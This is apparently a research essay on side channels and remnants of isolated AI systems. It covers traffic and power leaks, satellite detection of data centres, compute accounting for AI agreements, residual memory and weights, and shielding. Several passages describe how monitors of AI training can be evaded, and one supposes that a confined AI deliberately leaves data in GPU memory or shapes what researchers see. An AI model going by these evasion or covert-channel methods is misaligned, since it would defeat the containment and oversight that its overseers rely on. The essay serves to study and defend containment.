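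The length and timing of tokens can reveal part of a reply's text or its topic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 53%. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr used timing. Many systems have shortcuts that produce predictable text faster, so the timing of a reply depends on its content. On open-source systems, Carlini and Nasr could distinguish topics, such as medical advice and programming help, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language. They also tested defences that stopped their attacks completely.

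In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked each of 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the topic from the size and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 models, the classifiers came close to perfect on a standard score. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about that topic.

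That projection goes further than the data can support. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had raised a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an observer would get more false alarms than there were real targets. The classifiers clearly detect the topic, but the test was too small to show that they could find something so rare without error. Several providers introduced initial countermeasures after the two researchers contacted them. The researchers tested three kinds of countermeasure, all of which reduced the leak but none of which eliminated it.

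The same traffic also reveals which model is answering. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten models was in use with 97.7% accuracy. Picking one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information, and the sizes of the bursts in which replies arrived supplied 3.02 bits. From the replies alone, they sorted questions into six categories, such as mathematics or summarising, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for random guessing. Where several AI agents worked together, the traffic showed which of ten kinds of task they were doing in up to 90.7% of cases.

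An air gap removes all of these leaks, because there is no network traffic to observe. They return if the AI answers questions over a network, as an oracle might, even if the encryption is perfect.

### Power and radio emissions from AI chips

Studies of power use and electromagnetic emissions are more relevant to a machine with no network. In 2026, researchers began using these signals to recover language models' inputs and outputs.

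Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, studied a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. They held a probe against the circuit board and recorded its emissions while the model wrote. When the model's next word was one of 50 sensitive terms, such as "cancer", they identified it 97.2% of the time. For words they had not recorded beforehand, 67% of the time the right one was among their first hundred guesses, out of about 128,000 possible tokens. They also recovered the gist of what users had typed. The conditions were favourable, because the processor ran at a fixed speed and the model always wrote the word in the same position of a two-token reply.

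A large model runs on many chips that each do thousands of things at once, which makes any single value much harder to isolate. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much less an observer learns from the power use of a whole GPU. They gave comments by fictional people to a model that compresses earlier conversation into a fixed-size memory. They then had the model process the same neutral text for each person and tried to infer the person's age from the GPU's power readings. Their estimates were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the same typical age for everyone. In a set-up closer to a real service, the error was 9.6 years. An observer with an ordinary user account could take the readings, but the 7.8-year result required more than five minutes of repeated requests per person.

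In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues put one step of such a model on a programmable chip and fixed the order and timing of every operation. They could still tell from the chip's power use alone which of four possible facts about a person was in memory. They were right in 51 of 64 cases, where guessing would average 16. This confirms that constant timing does not hide the data in a language model, as the matrix experiments suggested. They advise companies that rent out GPUs to treat power readings as customers' private data.

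Observers who share the chip learn more about a computation than those who only read the chip's power meter. *SparLeak* (2026) reports that programs sharing a GPU with a model recovered 87% of the words it produced. But an isolated AI would presumably not share its chips with strangers, so an outsider would have to measure from a distance.

Horvath and colleagues tried to recover the weights of a language model with about a billion parameters, using an antenna placed behind glass, one metre from the GPU. For each of three weights, they assumed that they already knew the seven neighbouring ones, which left 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The emissions therefore carry information about individual weights at one metre, but the researchers say that this has little practical use so far and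 that extracting a whole model remains an unsolved problem. Coarser facts, such as the number of tokens the model had produced, were visible in the signal without elaborate analysis.

An outsider could probably learn only coarse facts about a sealed AI, such as when it is running, roughly how much it writes and perhaps which known model it resembles. A whole building's electricity meter would show even less about a single chip, because it measures the combined power use of everything inside.

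### Plans and goals

Researchers have recovered fairly specific kinds of information from AI systems. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) says that earlier power studies revealed models' types, structures, weights and inputs, and shows that power use can also reveal whether an example was in the training data. Network traffic has revealed topics, tasks and some text. No published study has recovered a large model's plans or goals from its power use, emissions or timing.

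The closest result comes from *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), in which people instructed an AI agent either to ask the user before taking an important action or to act without asking. Another program on the same GPU timed its own work to infer which instruction the agent had been given. It was right 94% of the time in the main test. On tasks where both instructions led to the same decision, the agent's behaviour could not reveal the instruction, but the program was still right 89% of the time.

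This was much easier than discovering an unknown goal, because the observer knew the exact wording of both instructions and had already recorded the agent doing the same task under each. If the two instructions were equally likely, the secret was one bit, and a reading that is right 94% of the time supplies about two-thirds of it. The observer was also easy to notice, because its measurements slowed the agent from about 2.5 seconds per task to 7.5. A timing program on a separate partition of the GPU detected nothing.

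Almost all the studies of AI systems depend on this kind of preparation. Researchers record many examples whose answers they know, train a classifier on them, and apply it to a new recording. To detect a goal this way, they would need recordings of models known to have that goal and of otherwise similar models known to lack it. Nobody has such recordings for an AI that people have isolated because they don't understand it.

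There is also a limit that better instruments cannot remove. Power and timing depend on a goal only through the computation that the goal influences. In the notation of information theory, if G is the goal, R a complete record of the computation and X what an outsider measures, then

I(G; X) ≤ I(G; R),

where I is mutual information. An outsider with a power meter can therefore learn no more about the goal than the complete record contains, and in practice will learn far less. Even a thief who reconstructed every weight would only have a copy of the model, and would still have to work out what it was trying to do.

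Some leaks could still reveal that an agent is planning. Kalyanapu and colleagues list the "planner state" of a software framework for AI agents among the things their timing leak might expose, because the planner uses the accelerator only at certain moments. That would show when an agent plans but not what it plans, and their main results do not include a test of it. The lack of results on goals does not prove that a leak revealing them is impossible, since none of these researchers looked for one. If developers had two versions of a model, one known to pursue a hidden aim and one known not to, a classifier might learn to tell their power traces apart, as one did with the two instructions.

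## What does the scale of a computation reveal from outside?

Outsiders can observe a large AI's compute footprint even if the AI never sends anything. A developer who unplugs every network cable still needs a grid connection, cooling equipment, thousands of chips and often months of running time. The building's electricity meter shows how much power all its chips use together.

### Finding a data centre

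AI data centres are large and hot, so people can find many of them in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute does this for a public database. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Images taken over time show when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and finish, which gives a rough opening date.

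The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site needs at least as much cooling capacity as its computers draw in power. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI used the model to estimate their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit for the site corresponds to about 212 MW.

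The method sometimes fails. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimates of how much power a site's computers can draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

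Air-quality permits fill some of the gaps. American data centres normally need one because their diesel generators pollute, and it lists the number and capacity of the generators. Operators often buy enough generators to cover a site's peak power, though less often at the largest sites. Estimates of which companies own which chips suggest which chips a site contains, and therefore how much computation it gets from each watt. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of power based on different evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

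All these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs that would match a site's performance. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. With 1,000, its chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The paper concludes that outsiders can find most sites above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that. This threshold relies heavily on one satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding small sites.

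A steady 10 MW load in electricity records doesn't identify an AI data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137, also draw steady power day and night. Chip sales figures do limit how many chips anyone could have hidden. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the number of chips at the largest secret site.

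### From electricity to operations

Suppose an outsider learns that a data centre drew 100 MW for 90 days. This is not an unusual size: the 96 sites in one edition of Epoch AI's database averaged about 157 MW for their computers alone. A watt is one joule per second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, so the energy is

E = 10⁸ W × 7.776 × 10⁶ s ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁴ J.

To convert energy into arithmetic operations, the outsider needs to know how many useful operations the site performs per joule. An H100 can manage up to 1.4 × 10¹², according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). A whole data centre does worse. Other parts of the servers and the network raise the power to about 1.74 times what the chips alone use, by Epoch AI's figure for a newer NVIDIA system, and cooling and electrical losses can multiply it by another 1.4. That leaves about 5.7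 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other. If they do half the work they could do at full speed, the site performs roughly 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, and the total is

N ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Several of these figures are guesses. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

| What the outsider doesn't know | Plausible range | Answer (10²⁶ operations) |
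|---|---|---|
| Power, judged from satellite images | 71 to 140 MW | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Utilisation, the share of full speed that the chips achieve | 30% to 60% | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Age of the chips | Two years older to two years newer | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Number format | 16-bit to 8-bit | 2.3 to 4.7 |

The range for power is Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, and the range for utilisation is an assumption. The range for age is based on the 1.34-fold yearly rise in performance per watt reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The last row matters because chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8 bits.

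If every unknown were at its low end, the estimate would be about 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and if every one were at its high end, about 14 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many. The unknowns are unlikely to all be at the same end, but older chips and low utilisation together would be enough to bring the estimate below 10²⁶. For a time, a US executive order required developers to report any training run above that number. An outsider who knew only how much electricity this site had used could say that it had probably done that much computation, but could not be certain.

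Even an exact figure for a site's total computation would not give the size of any one model. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. The total is therefore only an upper limit on what a single run used at that site, and a run spread over several sites could use more overall.

The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the observer. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much undeclared work a power meter could miss. They found that one operation on an A100 GPU took from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and the data. If the inspector has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The same meter reading could then come from a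 certain number of operations or from a larger number that each use less energy.

Their upper limit on undeclared work is the smaller of two quantities, the work that the unexplained energy could pay for and the work that would fit in the machine's free time:

hidden work ≤ min{ [(r₂ − r₁)D + ΔE] / r₀, free capacity }.

Here D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₂ are the least and most energy each could have used, ΔE is the uncertainty in the energy the machine uses for everything else, and r₀ is the least energy an undeclared operation could use, measured at 0.51 picojoules. The energy used by each declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, which is enough for about two undeclared operations.

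In the worst case, the limit on undeclared work is 1.16 times everything the GPU could have done in the declared format. It can exceed 1 because undeclared work may use a faster format. A limit that high rules out nothing that the machine's speed doesn't already rule out. In an experiment, a GPU used the same energy as in an honest run while doing extra work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so work can be hidden in practice, though perhaps not as much as the limit suggests. Further checks and assumptions lowered the limit to 0.059, but inspectors would have to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet measure, and assume that any hidden work is of a particular kind.

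### What kind of computation?

The rhythm of the power draw can reveal more than its total. In large-scale training, many chips compute together and then exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in readings from a meter on the building's supply. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective of eight kinds of disguise, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also made training need about two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

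These power readings came from a simulation, not a working data centre. The method also detects a regular cycle regardless of its cause, so other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger it.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPUs' own readings instead. Once a second, they recorded nine signals, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. None of the signals includes a model's weights, training data or code. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of GPU, for a total of 1,404 runs. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference (the use of a model after training), and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video processing. A classifier then predicted from the signals whether a GPU was training a model.

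The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of the recordings in the whole collection. It also raised a false alarm on about 3% of the recordings of GPUs that were not training, so if only one GPU in a hundred were training, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

Disguised training was a harder test. Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier, producing 20 families of disguised workload. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on ordinary workloads and other families, so that the disguise was new to it. Average accuracy was 95.2% on the 18 families designed without using the classifier's inner workings, and 92.2% on all 20, including the two that exploited those workings.

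The classifier's accuracy varied widely by family. It detected 15 of the 20 families more than 90% of the time, and those that used several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time. But its accuracy was 43% on one of the two families designed with inside knowledge, and 59% on one of the other 18. Someone trying to hide training would look for the disguise that works best, so the classifier's worst results matter more to an inspector than its average.

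The researchers used at most eight GPUs at once, far fewer than a large training run needs, and assumed the operator could not falsify the readings. An observer outside the building would not have these readings. But on one desktop computer, the power measured at the wall socket closely followed the GPU's own power reading, so some of the same information leaves the machine.

### Declared and undeclared computation

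People who study international agreements on AI want to use these leaks, which a developer would like to eliminate to keep a large AI secret. If a government promises not to train models beyond a certain size, other governments will want to check, and they could not do so from outside if that government could seal a large computation perfectly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared computation and searching for undeclared computation. For declared computation, inspectors check that developers produced their models as reported and that the models have the properties the agreement requires. For undeclared computation, inspectors look for secret work at known data centres and for undisclosed data centres. Satellite images and chip records help with undisclosed sites. For known sites, the paper proposes *compute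 accounting*. Inspectors confirm the declared work, for example by re-running parts of it, and add up how much computation it took. They then compare the sum with the site's total computation, estimated from power meters and other sensors. A large gap suggests that the operator left something out.

The earlier estimate shows why this is difficult. Suppose the site declares 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations but its electricity use suggests 2.3 × 10²⁶. The difference could be a secret training run, or the chips could have run at 32% of full speed instead of the assumed 50%. Baker and colleagues list how to calculate the best achievable utilisation for a given workload, and the corresponding power draw, as an unsolved problem.

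Unlike a distant observer, inspectors can install their own meters and record what the permitted work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one GPU by recording the current it drew during permitted work and then flagging anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, and it needed no examples of training to learn from. But it depends on a reliable recording of the permitted work, which the operator has a reason to interfere with.

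A correct total would still not be enough to check many of the rules governments might want. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives examples such as requiring approval before a company uses a new model, or banning the use of AI for fraud. Knowing the number of operations in a training run, or how a site divides its work between training and inference, would help very little in checking either rule. Cankaya therefore wants monitoring equipment to record evidence of every workload, with inspectors examining a random sample under conditions that protect trade secrets. This relies on access the operator has agreed to give, since the building's footprint does not contain the information. Baker and colleagues' plan also includes staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers, who may know what a model is for.

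### What outsiders still don't know

The public knows little about how much electricity AI companies use. FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint* quotes researchers at Lawrence Berkeley who found that companies and utilities disclose too little for reasonable projections of AI's energy demand. Newer research still has to estimate missing figures. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) ranks nine ways to determine a site's power, starting with reported figures and falling back on floor space or the number of chips. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) predicts missing capacities from features such as a building's floor area and the local climate.

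The fans and generators visible from above show how much power a data centre could draw, so a half-empty one may look the same as a full one. Many sites are also missing from public databases. Epoch AI estimates that its own covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Even when researchers know a site well, they may not know who is using the computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW of power for the computers at that site and performance equal to 199,000 H100s, but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the likely user "speculative".

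Much of this ignorance comes from lack of access. The utility that bills a data centre knows how much electricity it used, and an agreement could require the operator to share the figure. But access to that figure would not remove the uncertainty about operations per joule or show what the operations were for.

How visible an isolated AI is therefore depends largely on whether its developers are still training it. A training run that draws 100 MW for three months is hard to hide. Outsiders could tell that a large computation exists, estimate its size to within a factor of several and, with a suitable meter on the power supply, perhaps recognise it as training. They would not learn the model's capabilities or goals. Running a finished model can take far less power. Rahman and Tajdari ran one with 671 billion parameters on no more than eight GPUs, which together draw something like ten kilowatts,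 about a thousandth of the 10 MW at which satellite detection starts to fail. A company could train a model in a building that satellites can detect and then run it, sealed, in an ordinary office.

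## What remains after an isolated system is switched off?

When developers switch off a sealed AI, its power draw and emissions stop, but information about it remains. These traces can be in working memory, GPU memory, drives, logs and saved copies of the model. Some fade within seconds of losing power, while others last as long as somebody keeps the drive.

### Working memory

Data often stay in a computer's working memory after a program has finished with them. The program releases the memory for reuse, but usually nothing wipes it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) measured this in software that runs language models on personal computers. The researchers put a unique random code in each prompt and searched the software's memory for it after the model had replied. Each prompt left 13 or 14 readable copies, because the software copies the text whenever it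 parses or reformats it. After 12 simulated users had taken turns, the memory still held 110 copies of prompts from 11 of them.

The researchers then changed the software to wipe some of the places where it keeps prompts. This cut the number of copies to 78 and the volume of recoverable text by 69%, but they could still recover prompts from 11 of the 12 users. Clearing the model's own record of the conversation changed the time per request by less than 0.6%. Finding every copy was harder than wiping them, and Lampson similarly doubted that anyone could find every channel.

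Cutting the power erases working memory, though not instantly. Each bit is stored as an electric charge in a capacitor, and the charge leaks away unless the machine keeps renewing it. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues timed the loss on six PCs built between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a random pattern, stopped renewing it, and later counted the wrong bits. When half the bits are wrong, all the data is gone, because blank memory would match half of a random pattern by chance. At normal temperatures, complete loss took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds, depending on the machine.

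Memory chips lose their data more slowly when they are cold. At about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had typically decayed after ten minutes without power. One memory module lost only 0.17% after an hour in liquid nitrogen. Halderman and colleagues used this effect to recover the keys to encrypted disks. One common type of key, which can unlock a whole drive, may be only 128 bits long, and they could reconstruct it even when a tenth of the relevant bits had decayed.

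These measurements are 18 years old and cover no AI servers. Newer machines in the study lost their data faster because their memory was denser, but manufacturers also try to make memory hold its charge longer to save power. For a sealed AI, the risk is that somebody reaches the machine shortly after shutdown. Leaving the machine unpowered at room temperature behind a locked door removes most of that risk.

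### Accelerator memory

Operating systems normally wipe a finished program's working memory before another program can use it, but GPUs have not always had the same protection. *LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, January 2024) disclosed that some GPUs let one program read what another had left in local memory, a small, fast region used as scratch space. Trail of Bits, a security company, tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the flaw in products from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google confirmed it in some GPUs from Imagination.

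The researchers demonstrated the flaw on a language model with 7 billion parameters running on an AMD graphics card. Each time the model used the GPU, it left about 5.5 megabytes of data behind, which added up to about 181 megabytes per query. A second program on the same GPU could use this data to reconstruct the model's reply almost completely, though some words were missing, repeated or replaced by words of similar meaning. The researchers had replaced one routine in the model's software with their own version, so a real attack might be harder.

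Data left in the GPU's memory lasts until another program overwrites it, the GPU's software clears it or the power goes off. While a sealed AI has a GPU to itself, no other program can read this data. But if somebody stops the AI and gives the same GPU to another program without clearing it, that program could read what remains. An AI could also leave data there deliberately for the next program, which would make the memory one of Lampson's storage channels. Clearing the GPU between tests would help to keep each test separate from the last.

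Apple told Trail of Bits that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, while Qualcomm and Imagination released updates for some or all of their affected products. NVIDIA said its devices were not affected, perhaps because earlier research had exposed similar leaks in them. AMD began releasing a new operating mode in May 2024 and was still updating its list of fixes in July 2025, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. The mode runs one program at a time and clears the GPU's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, between programs. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes a similar feature that also clears local memory. AMD's mode is off by default because it slows a GPU that several programs share. A sealed AI running alone would lose little speed, so its operators have good reason to turn the mode on.

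Researchers and manufacturers have since found related flaws. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes one that let a program running under Linux read what another had left in a GPU's global memory, which is much larger than local memory. Version 6.10 of the Linux kernel fixed this flaw, which GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, dates to March 2025. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that some of its data-centre accelerators did not properly clean up registers shared between virtual machines, so an administrator of one virtual machine might have been able to read or change another's data. AMD found this flaw itself, rated it fairly minor, and had released fixes in June 2025. Both notices concern the same failure to clear memory before reuse, though neither reports that anyone recovered an AI's output.

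### Solid-state and magnetic drives

Drives keep data without power, often for years. Deleting a file usually removes its index entry but leaves its contents in place. On a magnetic hard drive, a user can erase the contents by overwriting them, because the new data go where the old data were. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, knew of no public demonstration of bulk data recovery from a hard drive overwritten this way.

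Overwriting is less reliable on a solid-state drive. Its flash memory can write small pages of data but can erase only whole blocks, which typically contain 64 to 256 pages. When a user changes a file, the drive therefore writes the new version elsewhere and leaves the old one on the chips, hidden from the user, until it needs the space. In one test, Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files and found up to 16 outdated copies of some of them.

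In 2011 researchers tested ways of erasing twelve solid-state drives. They filled each drive with recognisable data, tried to erase it, and then read the chips directly. Eight drives had a built-in erase command, but one of these encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Of the other seven, four erased everything reliably and two did so only if their internal software had recently been reset. The last drive reported success although all its data were intact.

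Overwriting an entire drive twice usually worked, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of the original data after twenty passes, enough for roughly a thousand long novels in plain text. Methods for overwriting a single file all failed, leaving between 4% and 75% of the file at worst. The researchers also applied a degausser, which ruins hard drives with a strong magnetic field, to seven flash chips. All the data survived because flash does not store data magnetically.

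The failure rates are too old to apply to current drives. But these drives still move data around and contain spare flash that users cannot reach, so overwriting a file doesn't guarantee that the old version is gone.

### What counts as erased?

The main official guidance in the United States is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September to replace its 2014 version. NIST defines sanitisation as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". This is a weaker standard than noninterference, which would require that nobody be able to learn anything from the drive. NIST asks organisations to decide how sensitive the data are and who might try to recover them.

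In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three methods:

| Method | What it does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Replaces the data in every location the user can reach, for example by overwriting | Simple recovery through the drive's normal connection |
| Purge | Removes the data with techniques such as special erase commands, and usually leaves the drive usable | The best laboratory techniques |
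| Destroy | Makes the drive permanently unusable, for example by melting or burning it | The best laboratory techniques |

An organisation may accept clearing for moderately sensitive data. For the remains of an AI that its developers consider dangerous, only purging or destruction would make sense, because governments and other capable groups might want them. According to the draft, overwriting a drive many times adds very little protection, degaussing alone is never enough for flash memory, and shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable. Even shredding is suitable only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much data in a small area.

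Cryptographic erase is a faster way to purge a drive. If a drive has encrypted everything on it, erasing the key makes the data unreadable in a fraction of a second, however large the drive. The method fails if anyone stored sensitive data before turning on encryption, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup. Users also have to trust that the drive erases the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard tell organisations to check the outcome of any erasure and to seek assurance from the manufacturer. A status message alone is poor evidence, as shown by the drive that reported success while keeping all its data.

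The final version leaves the technical details of most erasure techniques to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883, and concentrates on how an organisation should manage erasure as a whole. The management guidance may be more useful to AI developers than the technical details, because they deliberately make many copies of their data.

### Logs and checkpoints

Logs record what a system did, such as the prompts it received, its answers and any errors. Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training so that they don't lose months of work in a crash. Both are ordinary files, so they last until somebody erases them, and erasing the original doesn't erase any backups. Software may also keep records without its users realising. Ibrahim and colleagues found that some popular applications for running language models store prompts on disk as readable text. Those prompts survive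 a power cut, unlike the copies in working memory.

Developers who isolate an AI to study it have reasons to keep its logs and checkpoints. The logs may be their only evidence of what happened, and they may want to examine the stopped model in detail. Some organisations are also legally required to keep records, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise checking for such requirements before erasing anything. Logs and checkpoints therefore often remain because someone has decided to keep them, and better erasure tools would not change that.

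### Saved weights

Almost everything described so far is a trace of activity, such as a log or a leftover prompt. A later observer can learn what the AI did or what people asked it, but only as much as the trace contains, and the information may become less useful with time.

Saved weights are different because they are the system itself. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model again, ask it new questions, and train it to behave differently. A usable copy of the weights therefore still needs to be isolated after the AI is switched off. The copy does nothing by itself, but it needs as much protection as the running system, and possibly more, because a thief could run it without any of the original barriers.

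Weights are also easy to copy. Ibrahim and colleagues used four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, stored as files of 2.8 to 9.1 gigabytes. They could confirm that every test used exactly the same model by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file. At one byte per parameter, the 671-billion-parameter model that Rahman and Tajdari ran would take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive.

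If 4% of a log survives a partial erasure, an observer may be able to read that part, but a model with only 4% of its weights left almost certainly won't run. The surviving weights might still identify the model. Trail of Bits estimated that a query left about 80 megabytes of weights in the GPU's local memory, enough to recognise a publicly available model but not to rebuild an unknown one.

An AI's weights usually contain no record of conversations after training. To resume one, someone would also need the saved conversation or the AI's notes, which some servers store for convenience. In llama.cpp, a common program for running language models, Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw that let one user restore another's saved conversation, and it worked in all 200 trials. Someone with both the weights and this saved state could read the earlier session and resume it.

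To get rid of an AI completely, its developers would have to destroy every usable copy of the weights, including checkpoints, backups and copies on other machines. Cryptographic erase could make this easier. If every copy had always been encrypted under one key, destroying that key would make them all useless at once. But the weights are normally unencrypted in memory while a model runs (some hardware encrypts that memory too), so developers would also have to clear the memory or wait for its contents to fade. They can test whether a drive is blank, but that test can't show whether a copy exists somewhere else. And if the training data and code survive, somebody with enough chips could train a similar model.

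### What the researchers remember

The people who watched the AI also carry information out in their memories, which nobody can erase. A researcher who saw it solve a hard problem may remember the method. One who saw only that it succeeded still knows that the problem has a solution, which could influence what they work on next. Even if a confidentiality agreement stops them from telling others, they can still act on what they know.

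Researchers cannot memorise billions of weights, but they can remember an idea, and as the doctor's choice between two treatments showed, even half a bit of information can be very valuable. If the AI chose what they saw, it also had some control over what they remember. Developers can limit this kind of trace only beforehand, by restricting what the AI shows and who sees it.

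## Can the leaks be closed?

Some leaks are much easier to close than others. In a 1975 response to Lampson's paper on confinement, the computer scientist Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels, such as files and bills, with little loss of speed, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*. Covert channels, such as the load that a program puts on a machine, were much harder to close. Portland State University (2007) quotes Lipner as saying that closing them would impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

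Much of the difficulty comes from clocks, because programs that share a machine can learn about each other by timing their own work. A designer could give each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's activity, but the people using it would still have their own sense of time. Lipner thought it might be impossible to close covert channels on any machine whose programs share hardware.

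Closing one channel can also open another. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this can happen with a security rule of the time, which gave every new file the classification of the most secret file its creator had read.

The Purdue notes mention an easier alternative, which is to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. In practice, most defences do this, since each leaves some leak open.

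| Defence | What it blocks | Main cost | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and shielding | Radio emissions, light and sound | Space, metal enclosures, filters on cables and pipes | Slow magnetic signals, heat, total power draw |
| Fixed running time and power | Differences between one computation and another | Wasted time and electricity, larger circuits | The size of the machine and the fact that it is running |
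| Added noise | Weak signals in short recordings | Extra power | Anything an observer can recover by averaging |
| Separate hardware | Leaks to other programs on the same machine | Chips that sometimes stand idle | Anything measurable from outside the machine |
| A kernel with proven isolation | Leaks between programs through memory and files | Years of expert work | Timing and physical effects |
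| Trusted hardware with encrypted memory | Snooping by other software or the machine's owner | Special chips and trust in their makers | Side channels and anything the program sends |
| Computing on encrypted data | Reading the computation without the key | Far too much extra computation for large models | The scale of the computation and whatever the key holder decrypts |

### Shielding, filters and noise

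Radio emissions weaken as they spread, so an antenna ten metres from a machine receives roughly a hundredth of the power it would receive at one metre. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys ways to seal a data centre. Metal shielding is far more effective than distance. At 800 megahertz, where some memory chips emit, each 7 micrometres of mild steel cuts a radio wave's power to about an eighth, and a one-millimetre sheet contains about 140 such layers.

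The weak points of an enclosure are its openings for air, water and cables. Some existing enclosures that follow a US National Security Agency specification still cut emissions by a factor of ten billion. Matching that around AI racks would be difficult because they need so much cooling, power and cabling.

Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through the metal itself, but the low frequency limits how much data they can carry. In one experiment, researchers received 40 bits per second through a metal cage from 1.5 metres away. Shielding also works only against the device's own emissions. *ShieldBypass* (2026) reports that an observer can still learn about a shielded device by sending a signal in and studying what comes back.

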